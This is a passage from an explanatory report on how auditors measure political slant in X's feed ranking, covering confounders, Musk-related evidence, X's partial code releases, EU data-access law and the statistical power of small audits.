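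With these controls, right-leaning accounts no longer gained exposure relative to neutral ones (p = 0.92). Accounts that posted more agitating material did gain exposure. A reply or repost from Musk was associated with an average of 1.5 more participants seeing the account, or about four per thousand. Musk had interacted with 16.8% of the right-leaning accounts, 6.4% of the neutral ones and 4.2% of the left-leaning ones. Accounts that posted more about politics lost exposure, as did official business and government accounts and accounts that posted many links. Paid verification made no detectable difference to exposure.

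Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behavior and their closeness to Musk, not necessarily because of their politics. They caution that their findings may not be causal.

The results for left-leaning accounts fit this conclusion poorly. After the same controls, these accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones (p < 0.001). The controls removed the right's advantage over neutral accounts, but the left's loss implies that the right was still ahead of the left. A reward for agitation can't explain that loss, because left-leaning accounts posted more agitating material than neutral ones (22% against 12%) and should have benefited.

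Ranking can distort the measure of agitation, because the researchers calculated each account's share of agitating posts from the posts in participants' feeds, some of which the ranking system had selected. If ranking picks out an account's angriest posts, the account will look angrier the more ranking promotes it. An auditor can avoid this by sampling posts from each account's user timeline instead. The language model that labelled the posts could also have been more likely to label conservative posts agitating than comparable liberal ones, in which case controlling for agitation would partly control for politics.

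### Confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. A mediator is a step through which the cause produces the outcome. Auditors should control for confounders, but if they control for a mediator, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. In the Twitter analysis, the supposed cause is an account's political leaning and the outcome is the exposure the account gains from ranking.

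Suppose Musk replies to 20 of 100 right-leaning accounts and 4 of 100 left-leaning ones. Each reply brings the account 50 extra viewers, and nothing else affects exposure. Right-leaning accounts then gain 10 viewers on average, and left-leaning accounts gain 2. But an auditor who controls for replies will find no political gap, because accounts on both sides gain 50 viewers if they received a reply and none if they didn't.

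If Musk chose the accounts he replies to for their politics, his replies are a mediator. The right-leaning accounts gained because they were right-leaning, and controlling for his replies hides that effect. If he instead replies to accounts that post about rockets, and conservatives happen to like rockets too, the subject is a confounder, because it attracts both Musk's replies and the conservative followers who make an account count as right-leaning. This is plausible because Efstratiou's method, which scored accounts by their followers, classified SpaceX as right-leaning. Both explanations predict the same numbers, so a regression can't distinguish between them.

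The role of agitation is just as unclear. Combative people may be drawn both to one side's politics and to angry posts, which would make temperament a confounder. Or belonging to a side may lead people to post angrily, perhaps because their party is in opposition, as the Republicans were to President Biden in February 2023. Agitation would then be a mediator, and the slant might reverse after a change of government. But opposition can't be the general explanation, because Twitter's ranking favoured the British Conservatives in 2020, when they were in power.

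The right controls depend on the question. An auditor should control for agitation when testing whether ranking treats two equally agitating posts differently because of their politics, but not when testing whether ranking gives one side more exposure. Auditors should publish both results, since the first can be zero while the second is large.

Some control variables are themselves consequences of exposure. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* reports on two near-identical test accounts that followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. In January 2025, politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the politicians' posts but accounted for 37.9% of politicians' appearances in the "For You" feed, while the Greens wrote 23.3% of the posts and accounted for 5.2% of the appearances.

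The researchers then controlled for each post's views, likes, reposts, quotes and replies. Posts from the AfD, the BSW and the mainstream conservative CSU still appeared more often than expected, while posts from the Greens and the Social Democrats did not. But people can like a post only after seeing it. If X had boosted a party for everyone, that party's posts would have received more views and likes, so controlling for these would have removed part of the boost from the estimate. The remaining party effect is also difficult to interpret, because the model explained only 7% of the variation in appearances, compared with 6% without party. Differences in topic or wording between the parties could easily account for that extra percentage point.

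### What users' own tastes explain

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine users' tastes separately because their simulated platform ranked posts only by how likely each user was to like or repost them. The model had no party labels, but it could learn political tastes indirectly because it used the similarity between a post's author and the authors whose posts the user had recently liked.

Ranking favoured far-right members of the French parliament when averaged over all users, but within each political group of users it mostly favoured politicians whose views were close to the users' own. Far-left users, for instance, saw more posts from communist members and 31% fewer from members of President Macron's centrist party.

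A ranking system can treat each camp equally and still produce an overall slant. Suppose a country has 60 right-leaning users and 40 left-leaning ones. In a chronological feed, each sees 10 posts from politicians on their own side and 2 from the other. Ranking changes this to 14 and 1 for everyone. Right-leaning politicians go from 680 impressions to 880, a gain of 29%, and left-leaning politicians go from 520 to 620, a gain of 19%. The right gains more only because it has more supporters on the platform. The overall figure correctly reflects the increase in its politicians' reach, but it would be wrong to conclude that the system prefers them.

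Far-left users were an exception to this pattern, because they also saw more posts from far-right politicians. The increase reached 102% for politicians placed at 9 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. The researchers explain this with a second scale, which measures how much a politician's message is directed against elites. The far-right politicians who gained with far-left users shared those users' anti-elite position. If the researchers are right, the ranking was still matching posts to users' tastes, but the left–right scale was too crude to show it. Their explanation is plausible, though they found it in the same data as the anomaly.

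The simulation shows the effects learned tastes can have, but it does not establish what Twitter's ranking did. Among other simplifications, it treated each visit as independent, so a user's likes during one visit could not change the feed on later visits.

### When both camps' feeds move the same way

If X only matched posts to each user's politics, Democrats' feeds would move left and Republicans' feeds right. But in the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the conservative share of political posts rose for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Efstratiou's table shows a shift in the same direction for all three groups of participants.

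The November 2024 audit with AI-run accounts also found this kind of shift. Ranking increased right-leaning content by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and 24.5% for right-leaning ones, and the two increases did not differ significantly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes this as consistent with a "level effect", a general increase that does not depend on the user's politics. Left-leaning content did not rise significantly even for left-leaning accounts.

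A level effect is evidence against political matching as the whole explanation, but it is compatible with every other cause in the first table. Engagement is also a poor guide to agreement. Suppose a Democrat has a 3% chance of replying to a conservative post, to argue with it, and a 0.5% chance of liking it. They have a 0.5% chance of replying to a liberal post and a 10% chance of liking it. With X's 2023 weights, the conservative post scores 0.408 and the liberal one 0.118. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5, the conservative post would still score about twice as high as the liberal one. The French simulation, which counted only likes and reposts, would have ranked the liberal post far higher.

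Arguments with opponents can't explain the whole shift, because Republicans argue with opponents too, and that would move their feeds to the left. Both camps' feeds would move right only if conservative posts provoked more replies overall or some other rule favoured them.

Among the AI-run accounts, ranking increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but had no significant effect on toxic posts for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning content rose about equally for both, so a general reward for toxicity is unlikely to explain that rise. Polarising posts, which set social or political groups against each other, rose by 37% for left-leaning accounts and 26% for right-leaning ones, so a reward for division remains a possible explanation.

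Users' tastes mattered in the 2023 experiment as well. For each camp, ranking most strongly promoted activists from its own side, although the overall mix moved right for both. Calling the feed only "biased" or only "personalised" would leave out one of these effects.

### Musk's account in July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for special treatment of Musk's account by examining engagement with his posts, compared with those of other prominent political accounts, from 1 January to 25 October 2024. A change-point method, which estimates when a series departs from its earlier average, identified a break around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president.

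| Change after mid-July | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports a comparison of five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. The Republican-leaning accounts already had more views before July and gained about 952,300 more afterwards. Reposts showed no significant partisan difference before or after.

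Graham and Andrejevic concluded that X might have changed its algorithm to favour its owner, but acknowledged that nobody could be sure without access to the company's systems. In a later article, Graham still presented the jump as evidence of algorithmic bias.

Engagement counts are weak evidence of such a change. Musk endorsed Trump shortly after an assassination attempt on Trump, and Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the working paper never mentions the attempt. It would have raised interest in political posts under any ranking system, especially in posts by Musk, who had just become a leading figure in the campaign. The accounts chosen for comparison also differed by party. The five Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., and commentators may gain more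 from breaking news than legislators do.

In the German audit, engagement with posts by the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, rose sharply after Musk publicly backed the party on 20 December 2024. Millions of people had just heard about her, so publicity could explain the rise without any change to the ranking code.

Counting extra views in absolute terms can also make an account look favoured when it was not. Graham and Andrejevic used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose one account averages 5 million views per post and another 500,000, and a news event doubles both. The first gains 4.5 million more views than the second. Musk's account and the Republican-leaning accounts both started from higher levels, so some of their extra views may have arisen this way.

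The percentages avoid this problem, and by that measure Musk's views still grew about 52% more than the other accounts'. But reposts per view also rose, by about 42% for Musk and 61% for the others. Showing posts to more people would not by itself make each viewer more likely to repost them, so public interest had probably grown. A boost to Musk's posts may also have contributed to his larger increase in views, but more new followers or more visits to his profile could explain it too.

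Recordings of the same users' ranked and chronological feeds throughout July would be better evidence. If Musk's share of the ranked feeds had jumped while his share of the chronological feeds stayed level, general interest in the election would be a less likely explanation. Even then, a surge of likes could have raised his ranked share under the model's ordinary rules.

In one reported case of deliberate treatment, Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. The game took place on 12 February, the second day of the feed recordings that Efstratiou's team analysed. The large gain in Musk's reach in those feeds may partly reflect the boost, which may also have helped the accounts he replied to. An auditor can check how much one account contributes to a slant by recalculating the slant without it, but this does not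 remove the exposure that the account gave to others.

### The objection that audits ignore user choice

In YouTube audits, test accounts that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos, but real users seem to reach such videos mainly by other routes. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation consistent with both findings.

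In one simulation, 600 users chose among 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each topic had a different utility for each user, and the extreme topics appealed to only a few. The system recommended items that similar users had consumed. When users started with a far-right item and then picked at random from their recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to their own preferences, they never consumed extreme items more often than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue.

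Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits have limited value for measuring radicalisation or echo chambers unless the audits model how people choose. They propose calling a topic amplified only if users systematically consume it despite getting little value from it. They present their model as an existence proof, meaning it shows one way the findings could fit together but not that YouTube works that way. They did not test it with other parameters.

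The objection is stronger against claims about what people end up watching or believing than against claims about exposure in a home timeline. X users see a post just by scrolling past it, whereas YouTube users have to choose a video from a list. Many audits also use real people's accounts, whose histories already contain their choices. By the standard Horta Ribeiro's team proposes, Twitter's ranking may well have amplified political posts, since participants in the February 2023 audit valued the political posts in their ranked feeds less than those in their chronological feeds.

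A feed's slant can also come from tendencies the ranking system has before it learns much about a user. In the 2022 midterm audit by Duskin and colleagues, ranking moved the feeds of passive test accounts with politically neutral networks to the right, although these accounts had given the model no likes to learn from. New users see feeds shaped by these tendencies, and what they see can influence what they choose. In the 2023 experiment, people followed more conservative accounts after moving to the ranked feed. Treating users' choices as fixed preferences would therefore attribute part of ranking's effect to the user.

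To separate the two influences, an auditor can add a third account to the earlier test, in which one account does nothing and another with the same follow list likes posts. The third account copies the recorded choices of a real person. A slant that appears in all three feeds does not depend on the individual user's choices, while one that appears only in the third probably does.

### What would show intent

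To show intent, an investigator needs evidence that someone at the platform made a change in order to help one side, or kept a known slant for that reason. The most direct evidence would be an instruction from a manager, testimony from the engineers who carried it out, or a code history showing when someone added a boost and the reason they gave. Internal test results would also help if they showed that staff knew before a release that it would favour one party, though the company might have accepted the slant to increase engagement.

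A deliberate political rule is not always partisan. X deliberately filtered candidates' posts in Brazil to comply with an electoral court. The reported boost of Musk's posts in 2023 would be deliberate special treatment, but the reported motive was his own popularity rather than a party's. Labels for Democrats and Republicans in Twitter's 2023 code don't prove a partisan rule either, since Efstratiou and colleagues note that engineers probably used them for testing and monitoring.

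Outsiders could publish identical posts from accounts that match in age, followers and history and differ only in the party named in their profiles. If one party's posts consistently got more exposure before anyone had reacted to them, the system would be responding to party or to something closely tied to it. But a model can learn to respond this way from users' past behaviour without anyone writing a rule. Investigators would need the company's internal records to find out whether someone built the response in deliberately.

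## Auditing a ranking system that outsiders cannot inspect

When a post never appears in a user's ranked feed, an outsider usually can't tell why. The retrieval step may have missed it, the ranking model may have given it a low score, or a filter may have removed it afterwards. If 2% of an auditor's test accounts see posts from left-leaning accounts they don't follow, and 1% see posts from right-leaning accounts they don't follow, any of these steps could have caused the difference.

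Platforms can tell the steps apart because they can log each one. Outsiders usually lack the following information and have only partial substitutes for it.

| Missing information | What the auditor cannot establish | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The pool of candidate posts | Whether the system never retrieved a post or retrieved it and ranked it low | Collect everything friends published; for strangers' posts, compare accounts with one another |
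| The scores | How close a post came to appearing | Record the order of posts over many visits |
| The model's trained parameters | Whether the model predicts more engagement for one side's posts when all else is equal | Publish matched posts that differ only in party |
| The user's history | Whether the user's own past behaviour caused the lean | Use test accounts and log everything they do |
| Moderation labels | Whether low exposure comes from ranking or from a restriction | Compare what followers and non-followers see; ask authors for their label records |
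| Notice of changes | Whether a shift over time comes from the platform or from its users | Record feeds continuously and keep dated copies of published code |

The order of posts is a rough substitute for their scores. It suggests which of two posts scored higher, but not by how much. A tiny boost to the lower post would reverse the order if the scores were 0.070 and 0.069, but it would take a sevenfold boost if they were 0.070 and 0.010. On X, even the order is an imperfect guide to which post scored higher, because another program rearranges the scored posts to make neighbouring posts less alike, according to Antipov.

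In August 2026, X began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets users download information about moderation labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. Social Media Today reported that X offered it to a random group of accounts at least a year old. Users also need at least ten posts in the past month, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. An auditor could ask volunteers from both political sides for their files. If X had restricted 6% of the right's posts and 3% of the left's, the files might reveal the gap, but they would not show whether X's classifiers made more mistakes about the right or the right broke the rules more often. To find out, the auditor would need people to judge the same posts without knowing about the labels. Antipov describes the files as summary statistics, so they may not identify which posts to judge.

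### What Twitter's 2023 code revealed

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of the code behind its "For You" feed. The code contained labels for posts by Democrats, Republicans, "power users" and Elon Musk ("author_is_elon"). A senior engineering manager said the Musk label was only for tracking statistics (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm*). Executives said the party labels were old and had helped the company check whether it was promoting some groups more than others. Musk said he had not known about his label, and he ordered the party labels removed.

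Statistics can affect a feed without entering the scoring formula. Messing (2023) found in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the code sent figures for these groups to the system Twitter used to test changes before release. If engineers had to show that a change affected both parties equally, the figures could determine which changes went ahead. Suppose a new filter against false stories cuts Republican accounts' reach by 3% and Democratic accounts' reach by 1%. An equal-impact rule would block the filter even if it made no mistakes. The code does not show whether Twitter had such a rule. Twitter soon deleted the statistics code from the public copy, but it may have continued to collect the figures.

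Some readers of the released code thought part of it demoted posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced that part to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. Others mistook settings from a search tool for the ranking weights. An auditor therefore has to find out which part of the platform runs a piece of code before drawing a conclusion from it.

Twitter's release omitted most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts, along with the trained parameters and the data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in a Knight First Amendment Institute article that even the scoring weights were not in the code. Twitter kept them separately because it changed them often, and it had already updated the published file once. This probably explains why Messing, writing within days of the release, said a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, while Li and Gao's later simulation used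 13.5.

Even with the right weights, a reader can't work out a post's reach from its score. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 or 4, but Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave them two to four times the audience. Suppose a post needs a score of 0.06 to appear in a user's feed. Doubling a score of 0.02 leaves the post out, doubling 0.05 brings it in, and doubling 0.07 only moves it higher in the feed. The boost's effect on reach depends on how many posts are just below the cut-off, which only Twitter could know.

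### What X has published since

PPC Land reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within seven days, and again every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X released code on 20 January. By mid-May, its documentation listed one update, dated 15 May. Musk had also promised regular updates in 2023. Social Media Today reports that none followed, although Bekavac and Mayer's audit covers a version released in 2025.

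Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the January release was of little practical use to anyone trying to understand how X works. Later releases contained more, but none included everything needed to reproduce a real user's feed. The scoring weights in the next table are the published multipliers for likes, replies and so on. Engineers also use "weights" to mean trained parameters, the numbers a model learns from users' past behaviour and uses to predict those likes and replies.

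| Release | Scoring weights | Trained parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes, in a separate file | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | A small demonstration model | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | Not those of the live model | Synthetic data only |

The May release included a program that retrieves and ranks posts with the small model. According to *Phoenix*, X's guide to that part of the code, X trained this model on real engagement data and then froze it, whereas the live model is larger and X trains it continuously. For retrieval, X supplied only sports posts, about 537,000 of them from a six-hour period. An auditor could give the program a history of liking conservative or liberal posts, but it would still retrieve only sports posts.

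The rest of the May code was harder to use. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the Rust code that assembles the feed referred to more than sixty settings X had left out, including the weights for likes and reports. The Rust code was therefore not runnable, but X could correctly call the small model runnable because its Python program is separate.

On 13 August, X published the scoring weights, many of its visibility filters and the production code for training and running the model. The release includes rules that an outside auditor could hardly have inferred from feeds. Antipov describes a boost for new posts by small accounts, meant to place them around the 15th or 16th position. The published settings limit it to accounts with up to 1,000 followers and posts less than a day old. An auditor who saw small right-wing accounts gain exposure could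 now test whether small left-wing accounts gained as much. Some settings also depend on a user's experimental group, so two test accounts that behave identically may be subject to different rules.

X withheld other parts. An anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing* (2026), lists as missing the live model's parameters, the instructions given to the AI system that classifies posts, and the code that builds a user's history. X also replaced several severity cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. Without the real values, an auditor may know that a rule against abusive posts exists but not how many posts it affects.

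Published weights also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by early December 2026, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79, so an auditor who tracked only the penalty's weight would get the direction of the change wrong.

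Mick also found a rule against posts that solicit replies. According to X, the ranking does not count predicted replies to posts that a classifier has labelled as doing this. One switch for the rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was active. If it is, and one party's campaigners write more appeals such as "reply if you agree", the rule will reduce that party's exposure. To measure the effect, an auditor would need to know which posts the classifier had labelled.

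### Why the same code can favour either side

A ranking program learns which posts people react to, so its political effect can change even when its code stays the same. Suppose two posts compete for a place in the feed, and each is scored as 5 times the probability of a reply plus 0.5 times the probability of a like. In spring, the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply and a 4% chance of a like for the right-leaning post, and 0.6% and 6% for the left-leaning one, so the right-leaning post ranks first, with a score of 0.07 against 0.06. By autumn, after a change of government, people argue more under left-leaning posts and the model has learned to predict more replies to them, so the same formula could rank the left-leaning post first.

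| | Right-leaning post | Left-leaning post |
|---|---|---|
| Spring: chance of reply / like | 1.0% / 4% | 0.6% / 6% |
| Spring: score | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Autumn: chance of reply / like | 0.6% / 4% | 1.0% / 6% |
| Autumn: score | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The same formula with the same weights can rank a right-leaning post first in spring and a left-leaning one first in autumn. Narayanan writes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. He adds that Twitter could not release its models or its data without violating users' privacy.

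With the live parameters, an auditor could score chosen posts for an invented user and compare matched posts from the two parties. The auditor could not calculate the political mix of real feeds from the parameters alone, because it also depends on whom people follow, what they have liked and what others posted that day. Messing argues that the parameters and these inputs combine into a system that is effectively different for everyone, and that even someone who had them all would probably still need to audit the feeds.

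Published code is better evidence about explicit rules. Anyone could have found a multiplier for one party in the code X released, so its absence counts against such a rule in that version. But this evidence applies to the live platform only if X runs the code it published, with no undisclosed settings that alter the result.

### The chronological feed as a disappearing baseline

Paired-feed audits avoid most of these problems because they record what the system shows. But they need a chronological feed, and the platform decides whether to offer one. Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and took almost two years to bring the chronological timeline back, according to Fortune (2023). In 2022, it made the ranked feed the default again but reversed the decision within four days.

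X's AI model, Grok, now ranks the "Following" tab unless users switch to chronological order. Social Media Today reported that X turned this ranking on automatically for everyone with the latest version of the app and began opening the app on "For You", even for people who had last used "Following".

The chronological version may not be available on every device. Grok's instructions were to choose "Switch to Latest" from a menu, but in February 2026 a writer for PiunikaWeb (2026) could not find that option on an Android phone, even after updating the app. An auditor should check for the option on every account and device before the audit and throughout it.

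Losing the chronological feed would make ranking look less influential than it is. In the earlier example, right-leaning posts made up 56% of the ranked feed and 34% of the chronological one, a slant of 22 points. Suppose the platform starts ranking the second feed as well, and its right-leaning share rises to 48%. A long-running audit would then measure a slant of only 8 points, and the platform would seem to have become more neutral even though "For You" had not changed.

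A script can detect the switch from the posts' timestamps. In a chronological feed, each post should be older than the one above it, except for reposts, which are ordered by when the friend reposted them. If many original posts are out of order, the feed is ranked and the auditor should exclude that visit.

Without a chronological option, auditors would have to build the baseline from friends' user timelines. At ten seconds per timeline, collecting them for an account with 300 friends would take 50 minutes, during which the news and the ranked feed can both change. Using fewer friends would be faster but less realistic. The reconstruction would also have the problems with replies and deleted posts described earlier, and auditors could use it only to test whether ranking favours one side among friends' posts.

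### Legal routes to platform data

Twitter's API used to supply many of the posts and follow lists that auditors needed for a baseline, though it never supplied the ranked feed. In early 2023, the company ended free access, and Messing put the new price at $500,000 a year. That price made it much harder to collect friends' posts on a large scale or to repeat the February 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, which relied on the API for its baseline.

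The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors some rights that do not depend on a platform's goodwill. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most to their recommender systems and why. Auditors can use this explanation to decide what to test, but it need not include numerical weights.

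Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means predicting a person's interests or behaviour from their personal data. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, but so can a list of the most popular posts in a country. Auditors in the EU can therefore compare a personalised feed with one that does not use profiling, but the second feed may not be chronological.

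Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to data for studying systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public on the platform, which would help them rebuild the pool of friends' posts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect in October 2025, and their examples of such data include individual users' exposure to content, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. An auditor could use these records to measure slant for thousands of real users and see whether the platform knew that a change would favour one side. But researchers have to justify each request, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend it to protect trade secrets or security.

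In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its paid checkmark, defects in its advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. X challenged the fine in court. The Commission made no finding about political slant in its decision, so the fine does not prove that X's ranking favours one side.

A separate Commission investigation does concern X's recommender systems, and in January 2026 the Commission expanded it to include the move to Grok-based ranking. *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reported that the Commission also extended an order that month requiring X to keep records about its algorithms until the end of 2026. The order preserves records that could help show intent but does not give independent auditors a right to see them.

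French prosecutors have wider powers to look for intent. In July 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office announced a criminal investigation into suspected manipulation of X's algorithm for foreign interference. X denied the allegations and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm, and investigators searched its Paris offices in February 2026. Auditors will learn of any evidence of intent only if a court or prosecutors publish it, and a criminal case may end without anyone measuring how much users' feeds changed.

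### Audits by platforms and audits by outsiders

Platforms can run audits that outsiders can't. Twitter kept nearly two million active accounts on unranked timelines and recorded which posts stayed on their owners' screens, while Duskin's team had 18 usable test accounts. Twitter chose to publish the result, and in 2021 it held a public competition to find bias in its photo-cropping software. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

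This openness depended on Twitter's management, and under Musk the company dismissed its algorithmic transparency team, as Narayanan notes. A company can also decline to publish unwelcome results, so its published audits may be more favorable than the full set it ran. Joint projects with academics reduce this risk if the academics control the analysis and publication, but the platform still controls the system they study. Meta, for example, made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking in 2020.

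Outsiders can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find, but the platform can obstruct them by locking test accounts or redesigning pages so that scripts fail. Outsiders' samples are usually small, and they mostly have to guess at causes. Efstratiou and colleagues, for instance, could link exposure both to agitating posts and to attention from Musk, but without access to the live system they could not change its rules to test either explanation.

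Agreement between the two kinds of audit is more convincing than either alone, because they have different weaknesses. Twitter's 2020 experiment and Duskin's 2022 audit both found that ranking favoured the right. Twitter could choose whether to publish its result, while Duskin's audit used few accounts, so neither weakness can explain both findings. The agreement would be stronger evidence if both had measured the same version of the platform and the same kind of content.

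X has suggested another way to combine inside access with outside control. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that the company would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that the live system matches it. The August release contained far less than the entire codebase.

For the check to be useful, the reviewers would have to choose a random sample of real visits themselves. X would supply the candidate posts, user histories, settings and trained parameters from the moment of each visit, and the reviewers would run the public code and compare its output with the feed the user received. They could also measure the posts' political leaning at each step. If right-leaning posts made up 40% of the candidates, 50% of the top posts after scoring and 45% of the final feed after filtering, scoring would have raised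 the right-leaning share by 10 percentage points and filtering would have lowered it by 5.

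## How small a slant an audit could have detected

Outside auditors can save thousands of posts from a single test account, but they can rarely keep many accounts running. The 2022 midterm audit by Duskin and colleagues covers 90,544 posts but only 18 accounts. Treating the posts rather than the accounts as the sample makes the results look much more precise, and may lead an auditor to report a slant that other accounts would not show.

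### Why thousands of posts can be weak evidence

Posts from one visit tend to be about the same events, and visits by one account draw on the same follow list. Each day's feed also resembles the previous day's, because news stories last and the same friends keep posting. An extra post therefore adds little new information. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the auditor repeated the audit. Its simplest formula assumes that all observations are independent, so it gives too small a value when they resemble one another.

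Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, showed how badly treating repeated measurements as independent can mislead. To test whether TikTok hid one side's videos, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026. When they pooled the hourly records, the two sides of the Israel/Palestine topic differed in reach with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the sides did not really differ.) When they used one value per account, the p-value was 0.81. Across their three topics, 173,050 hourly records held about as much information as 960 independent videos, which came from only a few dozen accounts.

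They then shuffled the accounts' political labels 3,000 times, which removes any real difference between the sides. A sound test should still give a false positive in about 5% of shuffles. The account-level test did so in 4% of them and the pooled test in 95%.

### A worked example with 144 days

The 2019 bot audit by Chen and colleagues ran for 144 days and compared each bot's timeline with its friends' posts every day. Suppose that one bot's daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, which fades steadily over longer gaps. Both values are assumptions. The effective number of independent days is then

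144 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 16,

and the standard error is 0.1 / √16 = 0.025. Auditors usually define the smallest detectable slant as the one they would find 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no slant. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which reports an experiment on software downloads, gives the standard formula:

smallest detectable slant = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

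The smallest slant an audit can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 means that four audits in five would exceed that threshold if the true slant were this large. Here, the smallest detectable slant is 0.07. An auditor who counted all 144 days as independent would get 0.023.

| Day-to-day correlation | Effective days | Standard error | Smallest detectable slant |
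|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.036 | 0.102 |

The lower rows are slightly optimistic because the formula works best with large samples. For this reason, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) calculates power by simulation instead, using the same statistical model as in its main analysis.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a study can detect smaller effects but will miss them more often. In the example, an audit would detect a true slant of 0.05 about half the time and one of 0.025 about 17% of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 0.049 to be significant, so an audit that detected the 0.025 slant would report it as at least about twice its real size.

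Anyone can probably replace the two assumptions with real values. OSoMe's public repository includes intermediate data files and a script that calculates the bots' political scores over time, and Chen and colleagues supply the data behind their plots of the daily differences. In the main plot, they filled missing days with the last available value. This makes consecutive days look more alike than they were, so an analyst should remove the filled-in days first.

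### Three bots are still three accounts

Each group in the bot audit had three bots. If their daily differences were independent, the smallest detectable slant for the group would fall from 0.07 to 0.04. The bots were shown the same news, so the real figure is probably between the two.

Even 0.04 would apply only to those three bots. To learn about other accounts that start from the same news source, an auditor must use the variation between bots. Suppose the three bots have average slants of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12. All three lean right, but with so few bots the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.05 to 0.19. If the bots really differ, more days of recording would not narrow it much.

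In their audit, Chen and colleagues found that the *Breitbart* bots gained followers faster than the *Nation* bots. The p-value for this difference was below 0.001 when they pooled daily observations, but 0.060 when they calculated one growth rate per bot.

### From Cohen's d to posts per hundred

The bot audit reported Cohen's d, which depends on how much the daily differences vary as well as on their average size. Scoring 500 posts a day instead of 50 could reduce that variation enough to turn a "small" d into a "large" one, even if users saw exactly the same feed.

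A more useful figure is the number of posts that would have to change to produce the slant:

posts per hundred = 100 × slant / (score of posts added − score of posts removed).

If left-leaning posts score −0.5 and right-leaning posts +0.5, a slant of 0.07 means that right-leaning posts have replaced left-leaning ones in seven of every hundred places in the timeline. Someone who reads 30 posts a day would notice at most about two different posts. With author scores of −1 and +1, the same slant means 3.5 replacements per hundred posts. On the ±0.5 scale, it means 14 per hundred if the left-leaning posts are replaced by apolitical posts, which score 0.

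The auditor also has to say whether a figure is per hundred posts in the whole feed or per hundred posts with a link the auditor can score. If only a fifth of posts have such a link, seven per hundred of those posts is 1.4 per hundred in the whole feed.

### Did ranking affect every account equally?

In the midterm audit, ranking moved the feeds of accounts with left-leaning networks 0.120 to the right, with a standard error of 0.014. The corresponding figures calculated from the appendix are 0.109 for neutral networks and 0.075 for right-leaning ones.

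The model let the effect of ranking differ between these groups, but apparently not between accounts within a group. That would require a "random slope" for feed type as well as a separate baseline for each account, and Duskin and colleagues don't report a random slope.

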